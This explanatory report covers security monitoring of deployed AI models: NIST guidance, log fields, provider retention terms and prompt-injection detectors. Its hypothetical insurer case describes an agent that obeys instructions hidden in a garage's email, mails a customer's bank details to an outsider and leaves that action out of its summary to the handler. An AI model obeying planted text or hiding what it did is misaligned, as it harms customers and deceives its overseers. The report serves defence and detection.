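# Monitoring deployed AI models for security signals and handling vulnerability reports

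## What does it mean to monitor an AI model for security, and whose job is it?

Security monitoring of an AI model means watching it after release for signs that someone is attacking it or has compromised it, or that it could be compromised. The organisation that runs the model records its inputs and outputs and looks for unusual patterns. It also learns of problems from people who report them and from public notices about weaknesses in software it may be using. Software firms have done this for ordinary programs for decades. The work is harder for language models because they take instructions in plain language and may answer the same question differently each time.

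In a hypothetical case, a regional insurer buys a claims assistant, a chat program that reads the documents customers upload and answers questions about them. The software firm that sells the assistant built it around a language model rented from an AI laboratory. One Tuesday, an engineer at the software firm notices about forty image links in the previous night's replies, all to a web domain that the assistant had never mentioned before. The same week, a policyholder complains to the insurer that a reply ended in a broken picture. Meanwhile, the volunteers who maintain the open-source library that the software firm uses to display replies publish an advisory, a notice that describes a vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. The vulnerability is that the library loads images from any address without checking it.

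A fraudulent garage has been causing all of this by hiding a sentence in white text in its repair estimates. When a customer uploads an estimate, the assistant follows the hidden instruction and ends its reply with an image link whose address contains the customer's bank details. When the library fetches the image, it sends those details to the garage's server. Security researchers call the first step prompt injection, in which a model follows text in its data as if it were an instruction.

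None of the clues means much on its own. Forty unusual links could come from a formatting change, a call centre takes only a minute to close a complaint about a broken picture, and the library's advisory does not mention AI. The clues also reached different companies. The insurer had the complaint, the software firm had the logs, and the laboratory that trained the model had heard nothing.

### Task RV.1.1

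The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines these sources of information in a single task. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), numbered SP 800-218A, is a "profile" that adapts NIST's general Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to AI models. Under task RV.1.1, in the framework's "Respond to Vulnerabilities" group, software makers are to gather information from acquirers, users and public sources on potential vulnerabilities in their software and its third-party components. They are also to "investigate all credible reports".

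NIST wrote that sentence for ordinary software, and the profile repeats it unchanged from version 1.1 of the framework, which NIST released in February 2022. Booth and colleagues added three recommendations and a note for AI, and gave the task their highest priority rating.

The first recommendation (R1) is to log, monitor and analyse *all* inputs and outputs of an AI model to detect possible security and performance issues. This is demanding for a service that may handle millions of conversations, and what a log entry should contain is a separate, large question. Including performance matters because a team that looked only for known attacks could have missed the formatting oddity that the insurer's engineer saw.

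Under R2, users of a model should know how to report potential security and performance problems. A note (N1) narrows "users" to system producers and acquirers, the organisations that build on a model or buy a product containing one. Neither the policyholder with the broken picture nor an independent researcher who finds the hidden sentence is a user in this sense. The policyholder's complaint reaches the laboratory only if the insurer recognises it as a possible security matter and knows where to send it.

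Under R3, the organisation watches vulnerability and incident databases for AI-related concerns, including those in the machine learning frameworks and libraries used to build models. The image library in the example is not a machine learning library, but the task still covers it because the older sentence applies to every third-party component in the software. A team that searched only for AI advisories would have missed it.

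RV.1.1 is odd in two ways. First, Booth and colleagues say that deploying and operating AI systems is outside the profile's scope, and repeat this just above the table of tasks, yet the inputs and outputs that matter most for R1 exist only once people use the model. Second, R1 refers the reader to PO.5.3 for detail, but that task covers monitoring in software *development* environments. Its idea that tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold is useful, but it was not written for a live service. NIST probably treats learning about flaws after release as part of a developer's work and leaves running the service to other guidance. The developer is then expected to log everything and find the problems, with little guidance on how to do so.

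The other oddity is that the duty to investigate applies only to "credible" reports, but the profile's glossary does not define "credible". Its nine entries also leave out "flaw" and "vulnerability", although the definition of red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) uses both words. A workable definition is that a credible report contains enough specific, checkable evidence to justify an investigation. Each organisation must decide how much evidence is enough, and one that is short of staff has a reason to require more.

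### What standing the profile has

NIST wrote the profile as directed by Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not withdraw the profile. Booth and colleagues cite a 2014 federal information security statute as the authority for the document, and NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, updated in April 2026, still presented it as final.

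The framework that the profile builds on is being revised. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft published in December 2025 under the newer Executive Order 14306, adds practices on continuous improvement and reliable updates. It was open for comment until the end of January 2026. NIST's April page still listed version 1.1 as the final text, so an organisation that cites the profile in a contract should name the version of the framework it means. Industry still uses the framework, and CIS and SAFECode (2026), two bodies that publish security guidance, based their July guide to assessing software security practices on it.

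The profile is voluntary for organisations outside government. Its recommendations use the word "should". Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point to adapt, and they do not expect every organisation to do every task. A private company has to follow RV.1.1 only if a law, customer or contract requires it.

### Three roles and one supply chain

Booth and colleagues address three kinds of organisation. A model producer, like the laboratory in the example, develops an AI model. A system producer, like the software firm, builds software around a model, whether its own or someone else's. An acquirer, like the insurer, buys or uses a product that contains an AI system. A company can hold several roles at once. A laboratory that sells its own chat application is both a model producer and a system producer, and it is also an acquirer if its staff use a rival's AI coding tool.

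The profile does not assign RV.1.1 to any one party. Booth and colleagues expect a "shared responsibility model", as in cloud computing, where provider and customer each secure their own part. The acquirer can sign an agreement with the system producer, the model producer or both, setting out who does each task and how each party will show it has done so. In the 2025 draft of the general framework, Booth and colleagues are firmer about cloud and similar services, writing that the customer "should" establish such an agreement.

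In the insurer's case, an agreement of this kind would have to assign several specific duties. The software firm is best placed to log conversations, since they all pass through its servers. It would also watch for advisories about its own components. The insurer would promise to forward odd complaints within a set number of days. The laboratory would name an address for reports about the model's behaviour and say what it does with them. If the agreement left out any of these duties, the clues would stay with whichever party happened to receive them. An agreement can also assign only the tasks the parties think of in advance, and few insurers in 2024 would have thought to include a clause about broken pictures.

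There is a case for giving the model producer more of the job, because it alone can change the model and it could spot the same attack across hundreds of customers. But it often knows very little about what those customers do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that a developer does not know how its model is being used unless the company deploying it monitors that use and reports back. For example, the producer might see forty replies containing image links but have no way of knowing that this insurer's assistant never sends pictures.

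### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

People in the field use these words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about who should report what to whom starts there.

| Term | Meaning | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy | The assistant obeys sentences it finds in uploaded documents |
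| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker could exploit | An outsider can use that obedience, and a page that loads any image, to extract customer data |
| Hazard | A circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so | The assistant is live with the faulty library, and nobody has attacked it |
| Incident | An event in which harm, loss or a policy breach has actually occurred | Customers' bank details reach the garage's server |

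Some flaws are not vulnerabilities. If the assistant sometimes gives legal advice that the insurer's policy forbids, the insurer has a flaw to deal with even though no attacker is involved.

In ordinary software, "vulnerability" has always covered more than coding mistakes. In the draft of version 1.2, Booth and colleagues also count weaknesses that come from configuration settings, outdated risk analysis and incorrect trust assumptions. Even so, people who use the word bring habits from conventional software that fit an AI model badly.

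One habit is to expect a yes or no when checking whether a vulnerability exists. A given version of a conventional program either contains a bug or does not, and anyone who follows the steps in a good report will see it. A model's output is typically non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. Suppose the hidden sentence in the garage's estimate works one time in twenty. An analyst who tries it twenty times has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it work, and may close the report as false. She needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. But if a thousand customers upload its estimates, the garage can expect about fifty successes. A fix that cuts the rate to one in two hundred would still leave it about five. Whether the vulnerability then counts as closed depends on what success rate the organisation will tolerate,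 and conventional bug reports have no field for recording that rate.

The other habit is to assume that instructions and data are separate. Booth and colleagues describe the blurring of this boundary as a challenge specific to AI systems. Older software also has injection attacks, such as when a visitor types a database command into a search box and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the visitor's text to the database through a separate channel, where it is never treated as a command. A language model has no equally clean separation. The software firm's instructions and the garage's estimate reach it as one run of text, and it has to infer from the wording which parts to follow. Training can make it better at this, but programmers can't fix the problem by correcting a single line of code.

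That makes it hard to say whose vulnerability it is. The laboratory can argue that the model is meant to follow instructions, and the software firm can reply that it shouldn't follow instructions from a garage. Under the broad definition in the version 1.2 draft, the firm has its own vulnerability whatever the laboratory does, because it wrongly trusted the model's output enough to display it unchecked. This is useful in practice because the firm can fix its display page in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes far longer.

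### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, written by Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and published in March 2026, is the fullest account so far of how people who monitor deployed AI systems see the job. The team began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, partly drawn up with the help of three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, the first for experts from federal agencies (33 people), the second for invited outside experts (26), and the third for members of NIST's AI Consortium (157). The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216. The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off of June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

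This method shows what practitioners worry about, but it cannot measure how well anyone's monitoring works. The quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The material also predates the AI security incidents of 2026.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operational (is the service consistent?)
- human factors (is it transparent, and are its outputs good?)
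- security (is it safe from attack and misuse?)
- compliance (does it follow the relevant rules?)
- large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?)

The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, and that overlap causes much of the difficulty in security work. A customer complaint would probably fall under human factors, and a change in the style of replies under functionality. If separate teams own those categories, a security team could do its own job properly and still miss the garage case.

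The complaint most relevant to RV.1.1 is the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and that the plan for handling detected anomalies was also unclear. They also asked who is responsible for resolving incidents and who can act on a finding. The workshops took place nearly a year after the profile was published. The profile had excluded operation from its scope, so the gap is not its fault, but no other guidance had filled it to the participants' satisfaction.

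It was also unclear where to report problems. "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities? Unclear still," one participant said. The software firm in the example would face this choice. The image library has maintainers, version numbers and an advisory, so it is clear where to report a flaw in it. But the model's tendency to follow a garage's instructions is a behaviour that appears some of the time, and the laboratory's security team may not regard it as a vulnerability.

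## What should be recorded, and who is able to see it?

NIST advises logging every input and output but does not specify what each log entry should contain. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, asks for six fields: the exact input, its date and time, the user account that made the request, where the request came from, the exact output, and the version of the model that produced it. HITRUST also expects organisations to retain, protect and sanitise their logs according to their own policy, so each organisation sets its own retention period.

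In the insurer's case, the engineer found the image links in the exact output. She could use the account and origin fields to check whether the forty links went to forty customers or to one, and the model version to check whether they began on the night the laboratory updated its model. A summary such as "explained a repair estimate" would have left out the link.

Besides the question a policyholder types, the model's input includes the software firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation and the text of the uploaded estimate. The garage's hidden sentence appears only in this full input, so if the firm logs only what people type and read in the chat window, it will have no copy of the sentence that caused the trouble.

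An agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a mailbox or a command line, needs a longer record. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists what to add in mitigation AML.M0024, which Prompt Risk DB reproduces: the agent's intermediate steps and decisions, the data it accessed, the tools it used, any installation commands, and the agent's identity. Installation commands matter because an agent that writes code may download a package written by an attacker. The agent's identity matters because several agents may work under one employee's account, and the account field alone would identify only the employee. The entry lists seventeen attack techniques that logging helps to reveal, most of them forms of data theft or prompt injection. It also suggests that logging discourages attackers who want to stay hidden, which is plausible, though an attacker using a stolen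 account has less reason to worry about being identified.

### Trace identifiers and the OpenTelemetry conventions

One request to an agent leaves records in the application, at the model and in each tool. To link these records, the application creates a random number called a trace identifier when the request arrives and passes it along with every call it makes. Each program includes that number in its own records. A span, the record of one operation, has a start time, an end time and a pointer to the span that triggered it, so spans with the same trace identifier form a tree that an investigator can read in order.

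OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises such records across software from different makers. Its *Gen AI* lists field names for generative AI, including those for the messages sent to a model, the arguments and results of tool calls, and identifiers for the agent and the conversation. For a call to a model, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* always requires only two of these fields, the operation and the provider. It requires a few others when they are available, such as the conversation identifier and the name of the requested model. It also recommends recording which model answered, which is useful because a request for "gpt-4" may be answered by "gpt-4-0613".

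The messages, the system prompt and the tool definitions are "opt-in", so the software records them only if someone turns that on. OpenTelemetry warns that they may contain personal or other sensitive information. The list of fields for a model call also omits the user's account and the origin of the request, which have to come from the application's own records. A company could therefore adopt the standard with its default settings and get only two of HITRUST's six fields, the time and the model version.

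The conventions are also still changing. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry labelled them "Development", its term for a specification that is not yet stable. Version 1.37 replaced a scheme that wrote a separate event for each message. The database vendor Greptime (2026) explains that long conversations had produced so many events that they were hard to search. The same version also renamed the provider field. Later versions added retrieval, reasoning tokens and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, and the conventions have since moved to their own repository. OpenTelemetry tells makers of older logging tools to keep the old format unless the user asks for the new one. Two applications in the same firm may therefore use different names for the same field, and a search written for one will miss the other without warning. A firm that writes searches against the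 conventions should note which version each application uses.

### One email, eight records

Suppose the insurer also gives its claims handlers an agent that can read mail, look up policies and send messages. A handler asks it to summarise the morning's email. One message, from the same garage, contains a sentence in white text telling the assistant to look up a certain policy and mail the bank details to an outside address. With full logging, the request leaves eight records with the same trace identifier:

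1. The application records the handler's account, her computer's address, the time and her request.
2. The first model call has the system prompt and her request as input. Its output is a request to run the mail-reading tool.
3. The mail tool records its arguments (today's unread messages) and its result, the full text of three emails.
4. The second model call has those emails in its input. Its output is a request to look up policy 20418.
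5. The policy tool records that number and the customer file it returned.
6. The third model call has the file in its input. Its output is a request to send an email.
7. The mail tool records the recipient, the body of the message and a confirmation that it went out.
8. The fourth model call produces a tidy summary of three emails, which the handler reads. It does not mention the message the agent sent.

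An investigator would start at record 7, which shows a recipient nobody at the insurer knows, and search backwards for that recipient's address. The address first appears in record 3, in an email from an outsider, and does not appear in the handler's request. This pattern is good evidence of prompt injection and takes a few minutes to find.

Suppose the firm had not logged the text the agent retrieved. The investigator would see an agent, working under the handler's account, send a customer's bank details to a stranger. The cause might be an injection, a model error or a dishonest employee, and the handler would be the obvious suspect. For documents found by a search, OpenTelemetry specifies only an identifier and a relevance score. That is enough if the original is still in the mailbox, but much less useful for a web page, which an attacker can change an hour after the attack.

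If the firm had not recorded the version of the system prompt, an analyst who repeated the attack could misread the result. Say the firm edits the prompt on Thursday so that the agent must ask before sending mail. On Friday an analyst replays the garage's email, nothing happens, and she closes the case. If the attack originally worked only one time in twenty, she can't tell whether the new prompt stopped it or it failed by chance. The firm also can't work out which customers used the weaker prompt. OpenTelemetry has a field for a prompt's name but not its version, so a firm can either record the whole prompt or use the agent's version field and raise the number every time it edits the wording.

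Without the tool arguments, the log would show only that the mail tool ran twice and the policy tool once. The insurer would not know which customer to warn, and the firm could not search its other clients' logs for the same recipient.

Even a complete trace doesn't include the laboratory's records, which the laboratory keeps under its own identifiers. The software firm should therefore store the response identifier returned with each answer and quote it when asking the laboratory for help. A trace usually covers one request, so investigators need the conversation identifier to link several. If an attacker spreads the work over several accounts, neither identifier will link the requests, and the investigator has to rely on origin, timing and similar wording.

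### Who holds which part

In practice, different parties hold the eight records, and who holds each one depends mostly on where the model runs. The software firm would hold all eight only if it ran everything.

| Where the model runs | Model producer can see | System producer can see | Acquirer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the model producer's servers, called by an application the acquirer built | Prompts, outputs and the account, for as long as the contract allows; tool activity only if the application passes it back to the model | The acquirer fills this role itself | Everything its own application logs, but not the producer's internal checks |
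| Inside a product the acquirer bought | The text the product sends, under the system producer's account, and seldom which acquirer or person it came from | Conversations, system prompt, retrieved text and tool calls | Users' complaints, and any logs the contract entitles it to |
| On the acquirer's own machines | Nothing, unless the acquirer reports it | Nothing, unless its software sends data back | Everything it chooses to record, including network traffic and changes to the model's files |

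An acquirer can see the most when it runs the model itself, but no outside company is then comparing its traffic with anyone else's, so it also gets the least help.

Cloud companies that resell models complicate the first two rows. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's support forum, states that OpenAI cannot access the prompts Microsoft keeps for its Azure OpenAI service, so Microsoft does the monitoring. For Anthropic's models on Microsoft's cloud, *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a customer's question on the same forum, cites Microsoft documents stating that Anthropic processes the prompts on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. An investigator may therefore need to get the prompts from Anthropic and the account details from Microsoft.

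### The case against keeping everything

The logs of the insurer's agent would contain the stolen bank details in the policy tool's result, the model call that read it and the outgoing email. They would also contain everything customers and staff had typed, and people paste passwords, medical letters and unreleased accounts into chat windows. A full log gathers all this in one place, so someone who steals it gets more than the garage did. In version 1.27, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* already required any tool that captures prompts to let users turn the capture off, and listed privacy first among the reasons.

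Some customers can't accept any logging by the provider. Banks, hospitals and law firms must limit who sees certain documents, and many have negotiated "zero data retention", under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing each request.

Storage also costs money, though less than people tend to assume. If an assistant makes 100,000 model calls a day with 40 kilobytes of text in each, a month of logs is 120 gigabytes, which is cheap to store but more expensive to keep searchable. Repetition is the larger waste, because an application normally resends the whole conversation with every turn. A log of 20 turns therefore holds 210 copies of user messages (1 + 2 + … + 20) when 20 would do. Storing each message once and pointing to it afterwards removes most of this repetition.

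Many firms save money by keeping only a sample of traces, but this works poorly for security. A one-in-ten sample would hold about four of the forty image links and have a 90% chance of missing the garage's email. OpenTelemetry recommends making the fields that guide sampling, such as the model's name and the server's address, available at the start of a call, when nobody yet knows that the agent will send out bank details. Firms can avoid this problem by waiting until the end of each trace to decide whether to keep it, and keeping every one in which the agent sent, paid or deleted something, though this uses more memory.

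Companies can partly address the privacy objection by redacting logs and restricting who can read them. Software can remove card numbers and passwords before the log is written, but in a theft those numbers are the evidence. A workable compromise is to replace each number with a code that is always the same for that number, so an analyst can see that a customer's account number left the company without being able to read it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no Anthropic staff can read the conversations retained under that policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

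Analysts can also study conversations in bulk without reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation, the software groups similar summaries, and another model describes each group, leaving out personal details. Clio discards groups that are too small, and analysts browse the rest. Anthropic used it to find a set of accounts producing search-engine spam with near-identical prompts, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. Clio does not help where the provider has kept no conversations. The minimum group size that protects individuals would also hide a small attack. For example, forty poisoned replies among a million harmless ones might never form a group.

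### What the large providers keep

The usual period is thirty days. The table gives the terms for business customers as of November 2026, except for the Azure figure, which the consultancy IntuitionLabs reported in September.

| Service and terms | Customer text the provider keeps | Monitoring this allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days, longer if the law or serious harm requires it | Comparison across requests |
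| OpenAI, zero data retention | None, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Automated checks on each interaction separately |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | None beyond the same exception; the customer stores the text | Automated comparison across interactions |
| Anthropic API, standard terms | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Comparison across requests |
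| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Comparison across requests, with human review in controlled cases |
| Azure OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days, held by Microsoft | Abuse monitoring by Microsoft |

OpenAI applies zero retention only to customers it has approved and only to some of its services. Its conversation-storage service keeps text until the customer deletes it. If an agent calls a tool on a third party's MCP server, that party's retention rules apply to the data sent there. Microsoft also makes customers with highly sensitive data apply for a change to its monitoring. Anthropic keeps the scores its safety classifiers give to flagged chats for up to seven years, but the text for only up to two (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). Someone investigating a five-year-old case could therefore find a score without the text needed to check it.

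In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models, which its *Covered Models* lists. The company argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one of its examples, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each looks like a single odd question. AWS, which resells the models, blocks requests to two of them unless the customer has switched on data sharing with Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its risk report that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put business at risk if competitors did not follow.

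OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) accepts the argument about patterns across interactions but proposes to find them without holding readable text. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer keeps the conversations, or at least the encryption keys, and automated software examines them. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert. Anthropic then announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account and pay for the storage, and flags go to the customer's staff without Anthropic's staff needing to review them. Until that system is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible customers temporary zero retention on some of the same models, for internal business use.

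Both descriptions come from the sellers, and neither gives a detection rate. OpenAI also reserves the right, with written notice, to withdraw zero retention on particular models from a customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. The larger change is that if flags go to the customer, the customer needs people who can tell real ones from false ones. A large bank has them, but a regional insurer may have only one security analyst, who also has other duties.

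Any of these arrangements might have missed the garage's attack. Providers watch mainly for stolen credentials and customers who misuse a model. In this attack the customer was the victim, and every request came from a legitimate account doing ordinary insurance work. The software firm and the insurer therefore need their own logs, and should copy any supplier logs they rely on before the supplier deletes them. OpenAI, for example, keeps enterprise customers' compliance logs for 30 days and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously.

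## Which inputs and outputs point to an attack?

The engineer at the software firm had an easy clue because her assistant had never linked to that web domain before. But most attacks leave log entries that an honest user could also have produced. To judge an entry, an analyst needs to know which attacks and which harmless events could produce it.

### What each attack leaves in the log

Prompt injection appears as a sequence of two events, as in the email case. Text from outside contains an instruction, and then the assistant does something that fits that instruction better than it fits the user's request. Each of these is common on its own. Business documents often contain instructions ("return this form to the address below"), and a newsletter about AI security may quote an entire injection. Users also make unusual requests. If a handler writes "do what the broker asks in his email", she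 has authorised an outsider's instruction, and the tool calls that follow will look like an attack to anyone who hasn't read her request.

Links need a separate check. A web address with a long string of letters and digits after the domain can leak data, as the garage's image links did. But newsletters use such strings to count readers, and file-sharing services use them to authorise downloads. Comparing links against a list of domains the assistant normally links to will rule out most of these harmless cases.

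A rival can copy a model by sending it a huge number of prompts and training its own model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, and AI laboratories routinely do it to their own models to make cheaper versions. The signs are a large volume of requests on a few subjects, in nearly the same words, often from many accounts. Some honest customers' requests look similar. A firm comparing suppliers sends each of them the same few thousand test questions, and the insurer's assistant puts the same system prompt before every question it passes on.

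When a model leaks secrets, they appear in its output, where software can recognise many of them by their format. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others. One random number in ten passes that test, so some order numbers will set off an alert. Even a genuine match may be harmless, because customers ask assistants to repeat their own bank details. The analyst has to check whether the secret belongs to the holder of the account that received it. Leaked training data is harder to spot, since usually only the model producer knows what the training data contained. Anyone else may notice only a long passage that looks copied from someone's private document, such as a letter.

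A program usually identifies itself to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Someone who steals the key can run up the owner's bill and act under the owner's name. The log then shows requests from a new country or network, at new hours, in greater volume or on new subjects. A new office or a product launch could explain any of these changes except the new subjects. An insurer, for example, has little reason to start using a model to probe other companies' networks.

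Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took AI keys from their victims' software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. HITRUST requires companies to check inputs and outputs for signs of attack at least once a month, but a company that checked only monthly could have gone the whole three weeks without a check.

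Some attackers want to make a service slow or expensive. Very long outputs, prompts close to the maximum length and an agent that calls one tool hundreds of times point to this kind of attack. A programming error that resends every failed request, or a customer who uploads a 300-page building survey, can produce similar signals. The cause matters less here than in the other cases, because the first response is the same. RAND, a US research institute, recommends limiting the number of requests from each source and managing capacity so that no single user or request can degrade the service.

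In coordinated misuse, many accounts each do a small part of a forbidden job. No single account looks unusual, so the evidence is in what the accounts share, such as phrasing, a payment card or the hour of registration. Innocent users can share most of these traits too, such as thirty students doing the same assignment on the same university network. A user's technical skill is no longer much of a clue. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now stand out by how they orchestrate AI systems. It added behavioural signs from that study to its detectors.

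### How the detectors work

The simplest detector is a rule, such as an alert for any link to a domain outside the usual list. Rules take few resources, and an analyst can see at once why one fired, but each covers only what somebody thought of in advance. A rate limit is a rule that counts requests, tokens (words or parts of words) or money over a period. The difficulty is deciding whose usage to count together. The laboratory in the insurer's case sees one key for the whole software firm, so a limit on that key covers thousands of policyholders. The firm can set limits for each person because it knows who they are.

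A planted marker is a random string that a company hides in text nobody should need to repeat, such as a system prompt or a confidential file. If the string appears in an output, the text around it has probably leaked. A string of twenty random characters is very unlikely to appear by chance, so false alerts are very rare, and most come from staff testing the system. A company can also plant a fake password that gives no access but raises an alert when someone tries it, even if the company has no log of the leak. Markers can reveal only leaks of text that contains them, so a company has to decide beforehand which text to mark.

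To recognise attacks by their meaning, which rules and markers can't do, developers train a classifier, usually a small model, on many labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. The classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. An input classifier checks prompts and retrieved documents before they reach the main model. An output classifier checks the reply, sometimes while the main model is still generating it, so that the software can stop the reply before it is finished. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate (the share of harmless events wrongly flagged) at the same threshold.

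Other software compares requests with each other. It can convert each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and then count near-duplicates across accounts. It can also add up the alerts on each account. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. An account that sends 200 harmless requests has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, but would almost never get twenty by chance alone. Twenty flags could still reflect the customer's line of work, since a toxicology laboratory might repeatedly trigger a chemical weapons classifier.

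The most expensive automatic check is review by a second general-purpose model. The software gives this model the user's request and a tool's output, and asks whether the output is meant to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. A small classifier normally receives only the suspicious text, without the request. An analyst would need the request to clear the handler who told her agent to follow the broker's email.

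### Independent tests of injection detectors

In the broadest recent comparison, *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen injection detectors and two reviewing models on the text that an agent's tools return. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model, so every result was certain to be harmless. He then planted published attack texts, ran the same calls again and labelled every changed result as an attack. A third test set, BIPIA, contains attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

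The first two columns of figures below show how many harmless results each detector flagged at its normal threshold. The remaining columns show how many attacks it caught after Liu adjusted its threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless results flagged, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
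|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as reviewer | not tested | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

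A company that chose its detector by the BIPIA column would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo. At its normal threshold, PIGuard would also have stopped 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. For example, it gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

Liu traced this to the training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing a sentence from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on the attack text did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both sets of agent tasks, was trained on text in the format that agents receive, although the sources of its training data that Liu searched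 contained none of the attack texts from those tasks.

False positive rates were much more similar across the two sets of agent tasks than detection rates were, but rates on ordinary prose did not predict them. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of tool results in AgentDojo. The insurer's software firm can easily estimate the rate on its own data by running a week of tool results, nearly all of them harmless, through each candidate detector and counting the alerts. It should also count how many tasks had an alert. The AgentDojo tasks returned about 3.5 results each, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of results would interrupt about 3.4% of tasks if its errors were independent.

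The two reviewing models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on agents. That is less than the best small detectors caught, and it requires running a model with seven or eight billion parameters on every tool result. However, Liu tried only one wording of the question, and another might work better. Almost every detector missed attacks that were requests for an unrelated, harmless task. On the BIPIA examples of this type, PIGuard caught 93% and the next best detector only 39%. The garage's instruction was a different type because it made the assistant act.

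Harmless text that resembles an attack is harder for detectors to classify correctly. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two detectors trained specifically on injections wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of these inputs. Two general safety classifiers, one of them Prompt Guard 2, flagged 15% and 18% but caught far fewer attacks. Changing the threshold didn't fix the detectors the researchers trained themselves, because about a third of the inputs those detectors wrongly blocked had scores above 0.9. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost nothing in Liu's agent tasks, so its false positive rate depends heavily on who uses it. A security company that handles text about hacking all day would probably get more false alarms than an insurer that may rarely see any.

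All these figures come from fixed sets of published attacks. Every type of detector described here catches a smaller share of attacks when attackers adapt to it.

### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented classifiers in commercial use guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer has forbidden. Anthropic built them to stop requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the reply. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. Adding the classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from real use, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

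*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, since some replies look harmless without the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute. The paper then added a first classifier that needs less compute, so that the second reads only the conversations the first one flags. Anthropic explains that the first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it passes flagged conversations to the second classifier instead of refusing them.

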